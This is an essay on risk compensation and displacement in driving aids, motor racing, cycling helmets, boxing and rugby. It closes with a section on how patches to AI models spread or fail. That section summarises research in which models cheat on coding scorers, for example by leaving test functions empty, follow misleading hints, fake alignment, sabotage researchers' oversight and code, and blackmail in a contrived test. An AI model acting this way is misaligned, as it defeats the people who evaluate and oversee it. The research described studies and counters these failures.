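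Fridulv Sagberg and colleagues (1997) filmed taxis on the road between Oslo and its airport and surveyed the drivers. Taxis with ABS followed the car in front by an average of 2.2 seconds, compared with 2.8 seconds for those without it, a difference of about 13 meters at 80 kilometers an hour. The researchers did not assign drivers to cars, so drivers who liked to follow closely may have been more likely to have ABS. Still, the finding agrees with the Munich result, and Vrolix notes that the same team found less compensation for airbags than for ABS.

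How drivers learn about antilock brakes also affects how they drive. In a Canadian test with 81 people, those who had been able to see how much control the brakes gave them drove faster around a curve, accelerated faster and pressed the brake harder than those who hadn't.

### ABS in national crash records

Across whole countries, the harm from ABS in some crashes roughly offset its benefit in others. Leonard Evans and Peter Gerrish studied two-vehicle crashes in five American states in 1992 and 1993. On wet roads, cars with ABS were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. The net change was about 3%, well within the margin of error.

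This offset has little to do with risk-taking. A car with ABS stops sooner, so a car behind it without ABS may hit it. If every car had ABS, this part of the harm should largely vanish. The result for dry roads is better evidence on risk-taking, because ABS makes less difference to stopping on them. When both cars were moving, a car with ABS was 23% more likely to hit the one ahead. That estimate has a large uncertainty of plus or minus 15 points, but it suggests that drivers with ABS were following too closely or going too fast, as the Oslo taxi drivers did.

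Other crash figures fit risk compensation less well. Charles Farmer and colleagues (1997) compared General Motors cars made before and after ABS became standard in models that hadn't otherwise changed. The cars with ABS were in significantly fewer crashes that killed people outside them, but crashes that killed their own occupants rose by 24%, mostly because more cars rolled over or ran off the road. Peltzman described the reverse, with occupants becoming safer and people outside the car facing more danger.

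One explanation for the extra deaths is mechanical. With locked wheels, a panicking driver who steers hard slides straight on and perhaps hits something. With ABS, the car goes where he steers it, which may be around a pedestrian and into a ditch. Farmer's team credited the ability to steer for the lives saved outside the car. Drivers taking more risks could also explain the extra deaths, and the crash records alone can't separate the two explanations.

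The harm from antilock brakes also seems to have shrunk. In 1995 Ellen Hertz and colleagues found large increases in rollovers and in side impacts with fixed objects. In 2000, with more data, Hertz found that only the increase in rollovers was still statistically significant, though it was big enough to cancel most of the benefit. In Australia, Amanda Delaney and Stuart Newstead (2004) found fewer collisions between vehicles, about 36% more crashes in which a car left the road, and no net change overall.

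### Stability control and Hedlund's four conditions

Electronic stability control builds on ABS hardware. When sensors detect that a car is starting to skid, the system brakes individual wheels to bring the car back onto the line the driver is steering. In 2010 Farmer estimated that it cut a car's risk of being in a fatal crash by a third, and its risk of a fatal single-vehicle crash, the type that had become more common with ABS, by about half. He again compared models before and after the device became standard. The United States has required it in all new cars since the 2012 model year.

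Some drivers may have compensated for stability control too, but that can't have cancelled most of a benefit that size. Four conditions for risk compensation that James Hedlund proposed in 2000 may help explain why drivers would compensate for ABS but hardly for stability control. People are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice a measure, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no reason to change their behavior, or if someone controls their behavior tightly.

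| Condition | Seat belt | Antilock brakes | Stability control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticeable | Yes, but it does nothing until a crash | Yes, in any hard stop | Rarely |
| Affects the driver | Perhaps a feeling of safety | Yes, the car brakes and steers better | Hardly, in ordinary driving |
| Reason to change | A quicker trip | A quicker trip | A quicker trip |
| Free to change | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly |
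| Net result | Fewer deaths, little sign of compensation | Little or no net gain in early studies | Far fewer fatal crashes |

The last two conditions are the same for all three devices, since drivers always have some reason to hurry and the police can't watch everyone. Only the first two can explain the differences. A driver learns what ABS can do by braking hard on a wet street and feeling the car respond. Most people never feel stability control working, and drivers don't crash on purpose to test a seat belt.

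Such a table is easy to fill in once the results are known. Explaining displacement by the available substitutes had the same weakness. The Canadian test is better evidence because it varied what drivers knew about their brakes while the brakes stayed the same. The Munich results give some support to the condition about motives, if the new penalties caused the drop in accidents.

Some evidence on airbags conflicts with Hedlund's conditions, under which drivers should compensate little because they feel nothing from an airbag until it inflates. George Hoffer and Edward Millner looked at 21 car models that got a driver's airbag as standard in 1991. Injury claims rose relative to other cars for 16 of them, and collision damage claims rose for 18. Later work by Steven Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found the same pattern in some years but not in others. It also found that cars with airbags accounted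 for an unusually large share of fatal single-car crashes in Virginia in 1993. They concluded that people drove these cars more aggressively. Aggressive drivers may also have been more likely to buy them, which claims records can't rule out.

### Cars that steer and brake for the driver

With newer devices, drivers may pay less attention rather than slow down less. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car in front, was an early example, and Vrolix collects several experiments on it. In a simulator, Lena Nilsson had drivers approach a stationary queue, which the system couldn't detect. Those using it braked too late and crashed more often than those driving unaided, even though they knew the system's limits. In another simulator, 4 of 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed. On a closed track, Christina Rudin-Brown and Heather Parker asked 18 drivers to touch the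 brake whenever the lead car's brake lights came on, and with the system on they responded in time about a third less often. The effect was strongest in people who scored high on sensation seeking.

Partial driving automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Volvo's Pilot Assist, adds steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver must still watch the road and be ready to take over, but has nothing else to do for long stretches.

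In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported on two small groups of volunteers who each drove a car with partial automation for about a month. The 29 people in the Volvo were much more likely to look at their phones, eat or do other things with Pilot Assist on than when driving unaided. The 14 people in the Tesla drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 warnings to pay attention. As the month went on, they took their hands off the wheel sooner after each warning ended. They had learned what the system allowed, as the dealer in Jersey City had learned which days the narcotics officers came.

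Inattention may not cause more crashes if the system handles most situations better than a distracted human would. But in 2024 the Institute and its sister organization, which analyzes insurance claims, studied Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes. By contrast, automatic emergency braking, which most drivers never notice until it acts, has roughly halved the rate at which cars hit the vehicle ahead.

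The US road safety agency's investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, finished in April 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a part. The agency judged that Tesla's checks on drivers' attention had been too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. These crashes don't give a rate, because the agency had no matching count of crashes that Autopilot prevented.

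Drivers notice partial automation more than any of the older devices, and it takes over the task they are supposed to keep doing. They also have a strong reason to change their behavior, since using a phone is more interesting than watching the road. Manufacturers can most easily alter Hedlund's fourth condition, control, by using cameras that watch the driver's eyes or a system that shuts itself off after repeated warnings. In March 2024, the Institute rated the safeguards on 14 systems and found one "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor".

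## Helmets and other protective equipment in sport

The clearest evidence of risk compensation in sport comes from motor racing. As stock cars became safer, drivers crashed more often, but injuries did not rise. The evidence that cyclists take more risks in helmets is much weaker. In boxing and rugby, rule changes seem to have altered the mix of injuries, and this may have little to do with how safe the athletes felt.

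### Stock-car racing

Races run by NASCAR, the main organizer of American stock-car racing, are unusually well suited to research on risk compensation. Every driver must use the safety equipment, and the cars are much alike. The economist Russell Sobel pointed out in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that he could compare the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather. Studies of ordinary roads rarely allow such close comparisons.

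Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong support for the idea that NASCAR drivers offset some of the benefit of safer cars by driving more recklessly. According to Building Speed's blog post on the study, *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015), Sobel and Nesbit used races from 1972 to 1993 and estimated that a 10% improvement in car safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, which wasn't enough to raise the number of injuries. They also looked separately at five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, so that people who entered only a few races couldn't distort the result. Those five had more accidents as the cars got safer.

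If 2% more reckless driving means 2% more crashes, and a 10% safer car means 10% fewer injuries per crash, then injuries fall to 0.90 × 1.02 = 0.918 of their previous level. Drivers have then offset about 18% of the benefit. A later estimate by Andrew Maness is higher. According to the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2014), he studied 662 NASCAR races from 1994 to 2013 and found that recklessness rose by as much as 3.8% for each 10% gain in safety. On the same assumptions, that would offset up to about a third of the benefit.

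Maness also estimated that three safety measures together led to 3.6% more wrecked vehicles. The measures were a redesigned car, a track wall that absorbs some of the impact, and the HANS device, a collar tethered to the helmet that keeps the driver's head from snapping forward in a crash. NASCAR made head-and-neck restraints compulsory in 2001, the year Dale Earnhardt died in a crash at the Daytona 500.

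Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, treated a major NASCAR safety rule as a natural experiment, using race data that, according to Perfect Substitute's *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009), span the introduction of the HANS device. They found more accidents afterward and a greater risk to spectators and pit crews, neither of whom wear the device. Peltzman expected a similar transfer of danger to unprotected people on the roads, but later researchers mostly failed to find it there. The NASCAR rule covered every driver, so there were no unprotected drivers for comparison, and NASCAR was making other changes to cars and tracks at around the same time.

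Driver deaths didn't rise with the number of crashes. From Earnhardt's death until at least late 2015, no driver died in any of NASCAR's top three series. The extra crashes therefore seem to have offset only part of a real safety gain.

*Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safety changes in Formula One from 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, an offset of 100%. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

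A race rewards drivers for using added safety to go faster because only their position relative to each other counts. Suppose two equally good drivers get safer cars. If one of them tries a pass he would once have thought too dangerous, he may gain a place, and the other has to take similar risks or fall behind. Once both do so, neither has an advantage, and they have given up some of the protection for nothing. A commuter who drives faster in a safer car gets home a little earlier, but he loses nothing if other people speed up and he doesn't.

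The offset is probably limited because a driver who wrecks his car loses the race, however well his collar protects his neck. Fear of dying may have been a larger part of what held back Formula One drivers in the 1960s, so reducing it had a larger effect. That would fit both sets of results, though no study has compared the two sports directly.

The organizers don't necessarily lose from this. Sobel and Nesbit noted that some fans want to see crashes without seeing anyone hurt, and safer cars with bolder drivers give them that. Team owners were less pleased because they pay for the wrecks. Econlib quotes Geoff Smith, the president of Roush Racing, who complained of "an undeserved complacency" after other drivers had wrecked his team's cars three times in a season. Drivers' memories may matter too. Building Speed counted only 8 full-time drivers in NASCAR's top series in 2015 who had been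 racing there in 2001, out of more than 43.

### Motorists' behavior around helmeted cyclists

A bicycle helmet could change the behavior of the cyclist or of passing motorists. People often cite the research on motorists as evidence of risk compensation, but the motorists aren't the ones wearing the helmet.

The psychologist Ian Walker rode a bicycle with hidden sensors around Salisbury and Bristol, sometimes wearing a helmet, and published the results in 2007. Drivers passed about 8.5 centimeters closer on average when he wore the helmet. He suggested that drivers thought a helmeted rider was at less risk.

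Olivier and Walter (2013), in *Bicycle Helmet Wearing Is Not Associated with Close Motor Vehicle Passing*, reanalyzed Ian Walker's 2,355 overtakings. Adjusting for vehicle size, city and his distance from the curb reduced the difference in passing distance with and without a helmet to 5.8 centimeters, which was still statistically significant. But they found no clear difference in how often drivers came within one meter, a commonly recommended minimum. Drivers did so in 5.2% of passes when he wore a helmet and 4.1% when he didn't, and after adjustment that difference could easily have been due to chance.

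| A pass counts as close if nearer than | Odds of a close pass, helmet relative to no helmet | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 m | 1.01 | 0.33 to 3.11 |
| 1.0 m | 1.13 | 0.76 to 1.68 |
| 1.5 m | 1.21 | 1.02 to 1.44 |
| 2.0 m | 1.46 | 1.13 to 1.89 |

Walker and Robinson replied in *Bicycle helmet wearing is associated with closer overtaking by drivers* (2019) that sorting passes into "close" and "not close" discards information, and that a slightly different definition of "close" would reverse the conclusion. By their measure, the whole distribution of passes had moved about a fifth of a standard deviation closer to the rider.

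They are right that the one-meter test was weak. Only about 110 passes were that close, so the data are compatible with even a 50% increase in the odds. Olivier and Walter also argued that the original sample was so large that it raised the risk of a false positive. But a larger sample makes small real differences easier to detect without making false positives more common. Their practical objection is better. The difference between helmet and no helmet was clearest among cars that were already more than two meters away, and it's hard to see how a car at that distance becomes dangerous by moving 7 centimeters closer.

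Walker was also the rider testing his own hypothesis, and he knew when he was wearing the helmet, which no reanalysis can fix. Radun and Lajunen, in *Bicycle helmets and the experimenter effect*, suggest that he could have turned his head more often when riding without it, which might have led drivers to expect a turn and give him more room. They call this speculation, but using a second rider who didn't know the hypothesis would have been a simple precaution. A critic writing on a University of Helsinki blog knew of no replication in another setting or country.

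So drivers did pass Walker slightly closer when he wore a helmet, but the reasons remain uncertain, and nobody has shown that this leads to more collisions. If drivers do respond to helmets, they resemble the Paris pedestrians who stood a little closer to strangers in masks. Someone other than the wearer would be taking less care, so the cyclist couldn't undo the effect by riding carefully.

### Whether helmeted cyclists take more risks

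The best-known evidence on whether helmets make cyclists themselves take more risks comes from a laboratory experiment that involved no cycling. Gamble and Walker (2016), in *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, told 80 people they were in an eye-tracking study. The eye tracker was a dummy, mounted on a bicycle helmet for half of them and on a baseball cap for the rest. Participants pressed a button to inflate a balloon on a screen, and each press earned them imaginary money that they lost if the balloon burst. On balloons that didn't burst, the helmet group pressed 40 times on average and the cap group 31 times. The helmet group also scored higher on a sensation-seeking questionnaire, 23 against 19. Gamble and Walker think the helmet made people think of safety without noticing, which made them bolder in general.

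The result would be striking because it contradicts Hedlund's condition that people don't compensate for a measure they haven't noticed. But the experimenters knew who was in which group and fitted the equipment themselves. Radun and Lajunen also point out that students at the university may have heard of Walker's helmet research. The questionnaire is meant to measure a personality trait, which a few minutes in a helmet shouldn't alter, yet it showed a larger effect than the balloon game. The balloon game also doesn't measure recklessness very well. Each balloon burst at a random point between 1 and 128 presses, so the best strategy is to stop at about 64. Both groups stopped too early, and the helmet group did better.

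Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate Gamble and Walker's finding that helmets make people take more risks, using 40 people and a different game. Players chose between a gamble that paid 11 cents or nothing and safer gambles with the same average payoff. The helmet group took no more risks overall than the control group, and the two groups' sensation-seeking scores were almost the same. The helmet group did show weaker activity in a brain rhythm that the researchers associate with cognitive control, and it chose the riskier gamble about half the time whatever the alternative was. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment had only about a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Gamble and Walker reported, so its failure to replicate their finding doesn't refute it.

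Studies of people on actual bicycles mostly have not supported risk compensation. Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2019), in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour*, found 23 studies with relevant data. Eighteen did not support it, 3 were mixed and 2 supported it. The two that did were Walker's overtaking study and the balloon experiment, neither of which measured how a helmeted cyclist rides.

This count needs careful interpretation. Ten of the studies suggested that helmet wearers ride more safely than other cyclists, for example because they are less often drunk, but that may only mean that cautious people are more likely to buy helmets. Several studies examined perceived danger, or risks unrelated to cycling. Jake Olivier, one of the two researchers who challenged Walker's data, co-wrote the review and settled disagreements about how to classify the studies. More persuasive evidence comes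 from the only three studies that observed the same people cycling with and without a helmet, none of which supported the hypothesis.

One of these three is more ambiguous than the classification implies. In a Norwegian experiment, people who normally wore a helmet rode more slowly without it, while people unused to helmets rode at the same speed either way. Esmaeilikia and colleagues say that slowing down when a helmet comes off is not evidence that people speed up when they put one on. They are right about new wearers, who are the people a helmet law affects first. But the regular wearers might once have ridden more slowly and sped up as they got used to the helmet, and a one-day experiment can't rule this out.

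Researchers in Bordeaux lent bicycles to 1,798 people, gave some of them free helmets at random, and filmed the riders at five places in the city. Men wearing helmets averaged 19.2 kilometers an hour and men without them 16.8, which seemed to be evidence of risk compensation, though there was no such difference among women. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018) explain in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets* that this doesn't show helmets made anyone faster, because the riders chose when to wear them. Men wore one in only about 5% of the observations. A man who rides slowly to work to avoid sweating might leave his helmet at home, then wear it for a long, fast ride on Sunday. The researchers also hadn't measured the riders' speeds beforehand. Comparing everyone who got a free helmet with everyone who didn't would have avoided the problem, but so few people wore them that the comparison would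 have shown very little.

A larger test comes from New South Wales, Australia, where the share of cyclists aged 16 and over who wore helmets rose from 25% in 1990 to 77% in 1991 after the state made them compulsory. Observers found that cyclists obeyed traffic rules slightly more often after the law. Like the seat-belt observations in Newfoundland, these observations include reluctant people who wear protection only because the law requires it. However, there was no comparison state, and obeying traffic rules is only one kind of caution.

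Later work hasn't fully settled the matter. *Effectiveness of bicycle helmets and injury prevention*, a review of earlier meta-analyses, concluded that the fall in deaths and serious injuries from wearing helmets probably outweighs any change in riders' behavior, but that it was unclear whether such changes help or harm. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites a newer study in which cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who said they never wore one. People who often cycle in heavy traffic have more reason to wear a helmet, so the danger could also have led to the helmet use.

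### Boxing without headguards

In 2013 AIBA, then the world governing body for amateur boxing, banned headguards for elite men, arguing that boxing was safer without them. Boxers had worn headguards for decades, so the ban made it possible to see what happens when a sport removes protection.

In *Use of Head Guards in AIBA Boxing Tournaments*, Loosemore, Butler and colleagues (2017) compared the World Series of Boxing, where boxers fought without headguards, with other AIBA events where they wore them, and compared world championships before and after the headguard ban. Without headguards, referees stopped significantly fewer bouts because of blows to the head, but cuts increased notably. For his doctoral thesis, *The Pathophysiology of Boxing Injuries*, Loosemore (2015) reviewed video of championships and found significantly fewer visible signs of concussion but significantly more cuts without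 headguards.

AIBA also had concussion figures. MDedge, a medical news site, reported a rate of 0.38% over 7,352 rounds with headgear, from a then-unpublished study that favored removing it. That is only about 28 concussions, so a few missed diagnoses could change the comparison. Charles Butler, who led the study and co-wrote the 2017 paper, chaired AIBA's medical commission, so the organization that made the rule also produced much of the evidence for it.

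The critics' main objection, made in *The Case for Protective Headguards in Amateur Boxing*, is that the studies before and after the ban used stopped bouts and punches to the head as substitutes for diagnosed concussions. A referee may stop a bout for a boxer who isn't concussed and miss one who is. Cuts can also distort the count, because a boxer whose bout is stopped early for a cut can't be knocked out later in it.

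AIBA changed the scoring at the same time. *Prohibiting Headgear for Safety in Amateur Boxing?*, a poll of the Canadian boxing community, describes the switch from computer scoring to the ten-point system that professionals use. Boxers will fight differently when judges reward different things, with or without headguards. The comparison with the World Series of Boxing partly avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the year of the ban, but that competition had its own format and boxers.

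*Concussions, cuts and cracked bones* (2022), a systematic review, concluded that headguards protect well against cuts and skull fractures but that their effect on concussion is uncertain. In laboratory tests, they reduce the force of a punch and how sharply the head moves. If concussions really fell when boxers stopped wearing headguards, something else about the bouts must have changed enough to outweigh the lost protection.

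Risk compensation is one possible explanation. Boxers without headguards may defend themselves more carefully, and their opponents may punch less freely for fear of hurting their hands. But a headguard also makes the head a bigger target and blocks part of the boxer's view, so he takes punches he would otherwise have avoided, without choosing any extra risk. Researchers can't separate these explanations from injury counts alone. They would also have to measure how boxers move and how often they are hit. The increase in cuts is easier to explain, since bare skin splits more easily than covered skin.

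Whether removing headgear is worth the extra cuts depends on how much it reduces brain injury, which is uncertain. Butler argued in Humber News' *Boxing headgear may be a weapon of its own, experts say* (2023) that a scar is worth accepting to avoid brain damage. Most of the Canadians polled wanted headgear to stay compulsory, and parents, women, officials and ringside doctors were almost unanimous. AIBA had planned to extend the headgear ban to everyone in 2018, but at the 2024 Paris Olympics women still wore headguards and men did not.

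### Headgear and lower tackles in rugby

Some rugby players wear soft padded headgear, which protects against cuts and grazes. *What evidence supports primary prevention strategies for sport-related concussion?*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that most found no link between headgear and fewer concussions across sports. It warns that young rugby players believe the padding protects them more than it does and may tackle more aggressively, even using their heads. If so, this is risk compensation, and because the headgear protects so little, a modest change in behavior would be enough to leave players worse off. In soccer, where the impacts are usually lighter, one meta-analysis found 36% fewer concussions among players with headgear.

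There is little direct evidence that young players change how they play when they wear protective equipment. *A pilot case crossover study of the use of padded headgear* followed 40 junior players of Australian football, about 12 years old on average, through 15 matches. Head contacts were about as frequent with headgear as without it. Boys had more body contacts when they wore it, which could be a sign of bolder play. However, this was one of several comparisons in a small study, and headgear is not meant to protect the body.

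Rugby's governing bodies have put more effort into changing the tackle, which causes most concussions in the game. In the 2018–19 season, England's Rugby Football Union lowered the legal tackle height from the ball carrier's shoulders to the armpits in the Championship Cup, a competition for second-tier professional clubs. The change was meant to keep the tackler's head away from the ball carrier's. The same clubs played their league matches under the old rule, which gave researchers a comparison group.

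Tacklers did aim lower, and they hit ball carriers in the head and neck less often. But the union ended the trial mid-season because concussions had not fallen. Keith Stokes and colleagues, who evaluated the trial, found a concussion rate about 30% higher than in the league matches, though the difference could have been due to chance. Tacklers suffered concussions at nearly twice the rate they did in the league matches.

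The position of the tackler's head seems to explain this. A player who bends to tackle lower puts his head near the ball carrier's hips and knees. Ball carriers often bend too, especially when they pick the ball up from the ground or take a short pass close to the opposition, and then the two players' heads can collide. Players had also spent years learning to tackle higher and had little time to change.

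The players followed a rule that changed their technique, and the new technique moved some of the danger from the person being tackled to the person tackling. This isn't risk compensation, because the players had no new protection to make them feel safe. It is closer to displacement, although nobody was trying to get around the rule. So telling players to be careful wouldn't solve the problem, but teaching them to tackle differently might.

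Later results have been more encouraging. In South African student rugby, van Tonder and colleagues tested the same change, from shoulders to armpits, and found about 30% fewer concussions, though this difference could also have been chance. The two trials' results are consistent with each other and with no effect. In 2019, France lowered the limit to the waist in its amateur game and banned two players from tackling one opponent at the same time. The French federation reported that head-to-head collisions fell by more than 60%. Such collisions are only one cause of concussion, and the English trial had also reduced contact with the ball carrier's head, so the French change should be judged by the number of concussed tacklers.

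## Training cheating and deception out of AI models

Lowering the legal tackle height in rugby reduced contact with the ball carrier's head, but concussions did not fall. Patching an AI model can have similarly unexpected results, because training a model out of one misbehavior can change others. The evaluator's three areas apply here with slight adjustments. The target is the misbehavior the patch is meant to stop. The catchment is everything else the model might do wrong, including the same misbehavior in situations the training left out. The control is a copy of the model without the patch.

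Anyone who has a model's parameters can copy it exactly, patch one copy and leave the other as a control, whereas Weisburd's team found no good match for its sites in Jersey City. But a catchment is harder to define for a model than for a street, which has a limited number of neighboring streets. Nobody has a complete list of the ways a model can misbehave, so researchers can check only the ones they think of.

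### Small amounts of good training can spread

Some of the best evidence that a patch can spread comes from research on how bad behavior spreads. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had the same effect. A copy trained on wrong answers about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Copies trained on correct answers did not turn malicious, so the bad content was the cause, not the extra training.

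The researchers then broke the model's internal activity into separate patterns and looked for those that had grown stronger. One of them was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and turning it down in the misaligned copies reduced their misbehavior. The researchers think that a model learns many kinds of character from the text it first trains on, and that training on bad code strengthens the characters who would write it.

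If that is right, narrow training in good behavior should spread too, and it did. About 120 examples of secure code cut the insecure-code model's share of malicious answers to 0.1%, and about as many examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%. The second result is a clear case of diffusion of benefits, since health advice has nothing to do with code. Wang and colleagues also checked a wider set of misbehaviors, and all of them became less common, though some had not returned to the original model's level when the training ended. The model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

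The fault in this experiment was new and artificial, which probably made it easier to reverse. Wang and colleagues don't claim that light training can fix every misbehavior. They also ran a preliminary experiment with models trained to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored 0% on the main test of malicious answers, but they deceived users more often and were more likely to sabotage oversight, which the main test alone would not have revealed.

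Other researchers have tried to produce broad improvements on purpose. At OpenAI, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and awareness of risk in realistic situations from health, science and education, and the models improved on a range of other safety tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) repeated the experiment with open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They got the same result with GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, but much weaker results with others. They suspect that their training data were not good enough for the other models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

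In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop patches for ten known faults, one at a time. The best patches also worked on a benchmark that the agents hadn't used, in longer simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows that the patches did more than teach the model to pass particular tests. The results are weaker evidence about faults that have no benchmark yet.

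### Cheating under four sets of instructions

Misbehavior can also spread from one setting to another. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from OpenAI, which had rewarded a "nerdy" version of its chatbot for metaphors about creatures. Goblins then began to turn up in conversations where they didn't belong.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems with a badly designed scorer. The model could write its own test function, and leaving it empty earned the same reward as solving the problem correctly. The system prompt always described the model as a programmer during training. The researchers then tested the model under that prompt and three others, one of which prohibited cheating.

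| System prompt in the test | Before training | After ordinary training | After training with the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer (used in training) | 0% | 49.8% | 0.2% |
| None | 0% | 41.8% | 0% |
| Helpful assistant | 0% | 54.7% | 0% |
| Cheating prohibited | 0% | 53.6% | 0% |

*Share of answers that cheated.*

The patch was an extra training penalty that grew as the model's behavior without a system prompt drifted from what it had been at the start. The researchers reasoned that a model has a default character that influences it under every prompt, so protecting that character should keep a bad habit from spreading. The penalty nearly stopped the habit from forming at all, and the model still learned to program better. It solved 44.2% of the problems under the programmer prompt, compared with 45.4% after ordinary training and 38.0% before training. A more conventional penalty on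 any change in the model's behavior also stopped the cheating, but it prevented most of the learning too.

This experiment had two good controls, the untrained model and the model with ordinary training. The catchment covered other prompts but no other misbehaviors. The researchers counted only the one cheat they knew the scorer allowed, so a different cheat would not have shown up in the table. They also applied the patch from the start, so the experiment tested prevention and leaves open whether the patch would remove a habit the model already had. When they taught the model to cheat by showing it examples, the same kind of penalty reduced cheating only under the other prompts, where the rate fell from 69.5% to 10.7%. Under the training prompt, it rose slightly, from 69.0% to 74.2%.

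### Safety training that works in chat but not on agent tasks

In the most realistic of these experiments, the patch worked in one setting but changed little in another. Researchers at Anthropic and Redwood Research, a nonprofit, gave a model information about ways to cheat and then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) report in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that the model learned to cheat and also developed other misbehaviors that nobody had trained. It cooperated with malicious users and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a coding assistant, it tried to sabotage their work, including the code for the study.

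The team then applied ordinary safety training, which rewards the model for good answers to chatbot-style requests. Afterward the model behaved well on tests that resembled a chat, but it still misbehaved on agent tasks, where it works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. That misbehavior was there before the training, which didn't reach it, so this wasn't a case of displacement. But a developer who tested only in chat would have concluded that the training had fully worked, and would have missed the misbehavior on the tasks where the model could do the most damage.

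More varied safety training helped, and so did inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable. This aims to keep a model that learns to cheat from also learning to break rules in general, and it does less to reduce the cheating itself. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, models trained this way still cheated in 23 to 45% of their answers.

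### How long a patch lasts

Developers often keep training a model after patching it, and customers may train it further for their own purposes. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how this further training affects a patch. The tests used multiple-choice questions, some with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen it. The exploit rate is the share of questions on which a model answers correctly without the hint but gives the hinted wrong answer with it.

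The researchers first taught GPT-OSS-20B to follow the hints, using 2,000 examples. They then patched it in several ways, including the ordinary one of training it on 1,000 examples of sound reasoning that ignored the hint. Their own method, PEARL, started the model partway through a cheating answer and rewarded it for getting back to the correct answer.

| Stage | Ordinary patch | PEARL |
|---|---|---|
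| Original model | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| After learning to cheat | 70.3% | 70.3% |
| After the patch | 5.9% | 2.0% |
| Patch, then 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 4.1% |
| Patch, then 2,000 cheating examples | 35.5% | 21.8% |

*Exploit rate of GPT-OSS-20B.*

Unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate under both patches, though it stayed well below the original model's 26.1%. Training on cheating examples raised the rate far more. The ordinary patch still gave some protection, since about the same number of examples had raised the unpatched model's rate from 26% to 70%. The patches lasted better in Qwen3-4B, where unrelated training barely changed the effect of the ordinary patch. That patch also held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

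One explanation for the fragility is that ordinary safety training mostly changes how a model begins an answer and gives it no practice recovering from a bad start. PEARL provides that practice, and its advantage was largest when the misbehavior was broad. The team repeated the experiment with a model that had become malicious from training on insecure code. The ordinary patch cut misaligned answers from 29.5% to 3.8%, but training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code raised the rate to 14.8%. With PEARL, it stayed below 2%.

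He and colleagues did little to look for other misbehaviors. They gave the patched insecure-code models the hint questions as a check on general ability, and after PEARL the model followed the hints slightly less often than the original model. This is a small sign of diffusion, but it comes from a single test.

*It's Just a Small Weapon (2026)* examines how well a broader patch, the training that gives a model a stable character, lasts through later training. Rewarding the model for going along with harmful requests raised the rate of harmful actions in agent tests by 6 to 11 percentage points, compared with the same training on harmless requests. Ordinary coding training did not raise the rate. The most extreme misbehavior stayed at or below 0.5% throughout. Character training therefore seems to wear off only partly when later rewards work against it.

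Leaving bad examples out of the training data would avoid the need for a patch if it worked, but it often fails too. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) traced some odd behaviors in Google's Gemini, including blackmail in a highly contrived test, to training examples written by another AI model. Having a different model rewrite the answers in some small sets of these examples removed the behavior, but deleting the same sets did not. The remaining examples apparently carried enough of the first model's habits to produce the behavior, in a form that nobody has yet identified.

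### Less cheating but more false reports

A patch can also replace one fault with another. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) began with the idea that models, like students, cheat more when things are going badly. They had models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or baking a soufflé, that went well or badly. The difference in the models' internal activity between the two kinds of story gave them a direction they call task badness. In Qwen3.6-27B, activity along this direction rose over about ten turns before the model cheated and dropped sharply afterward.

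They then subtracted some of this direction while the model was working, a technique called steering. The model was asked to repair a program whose tests contradicted each other. It could pass them only by cheating, and the right response was to point out the contradiction.

| Strength of steering | Runs that cheated | Replies after a rejection that pointed out the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | – |
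| −0.125 | 83% | – |
| −0.25 | 39% | 99% |
| −0.375 | 10% | 54% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 10% |

*The last column covers only runs that did not cheat.*

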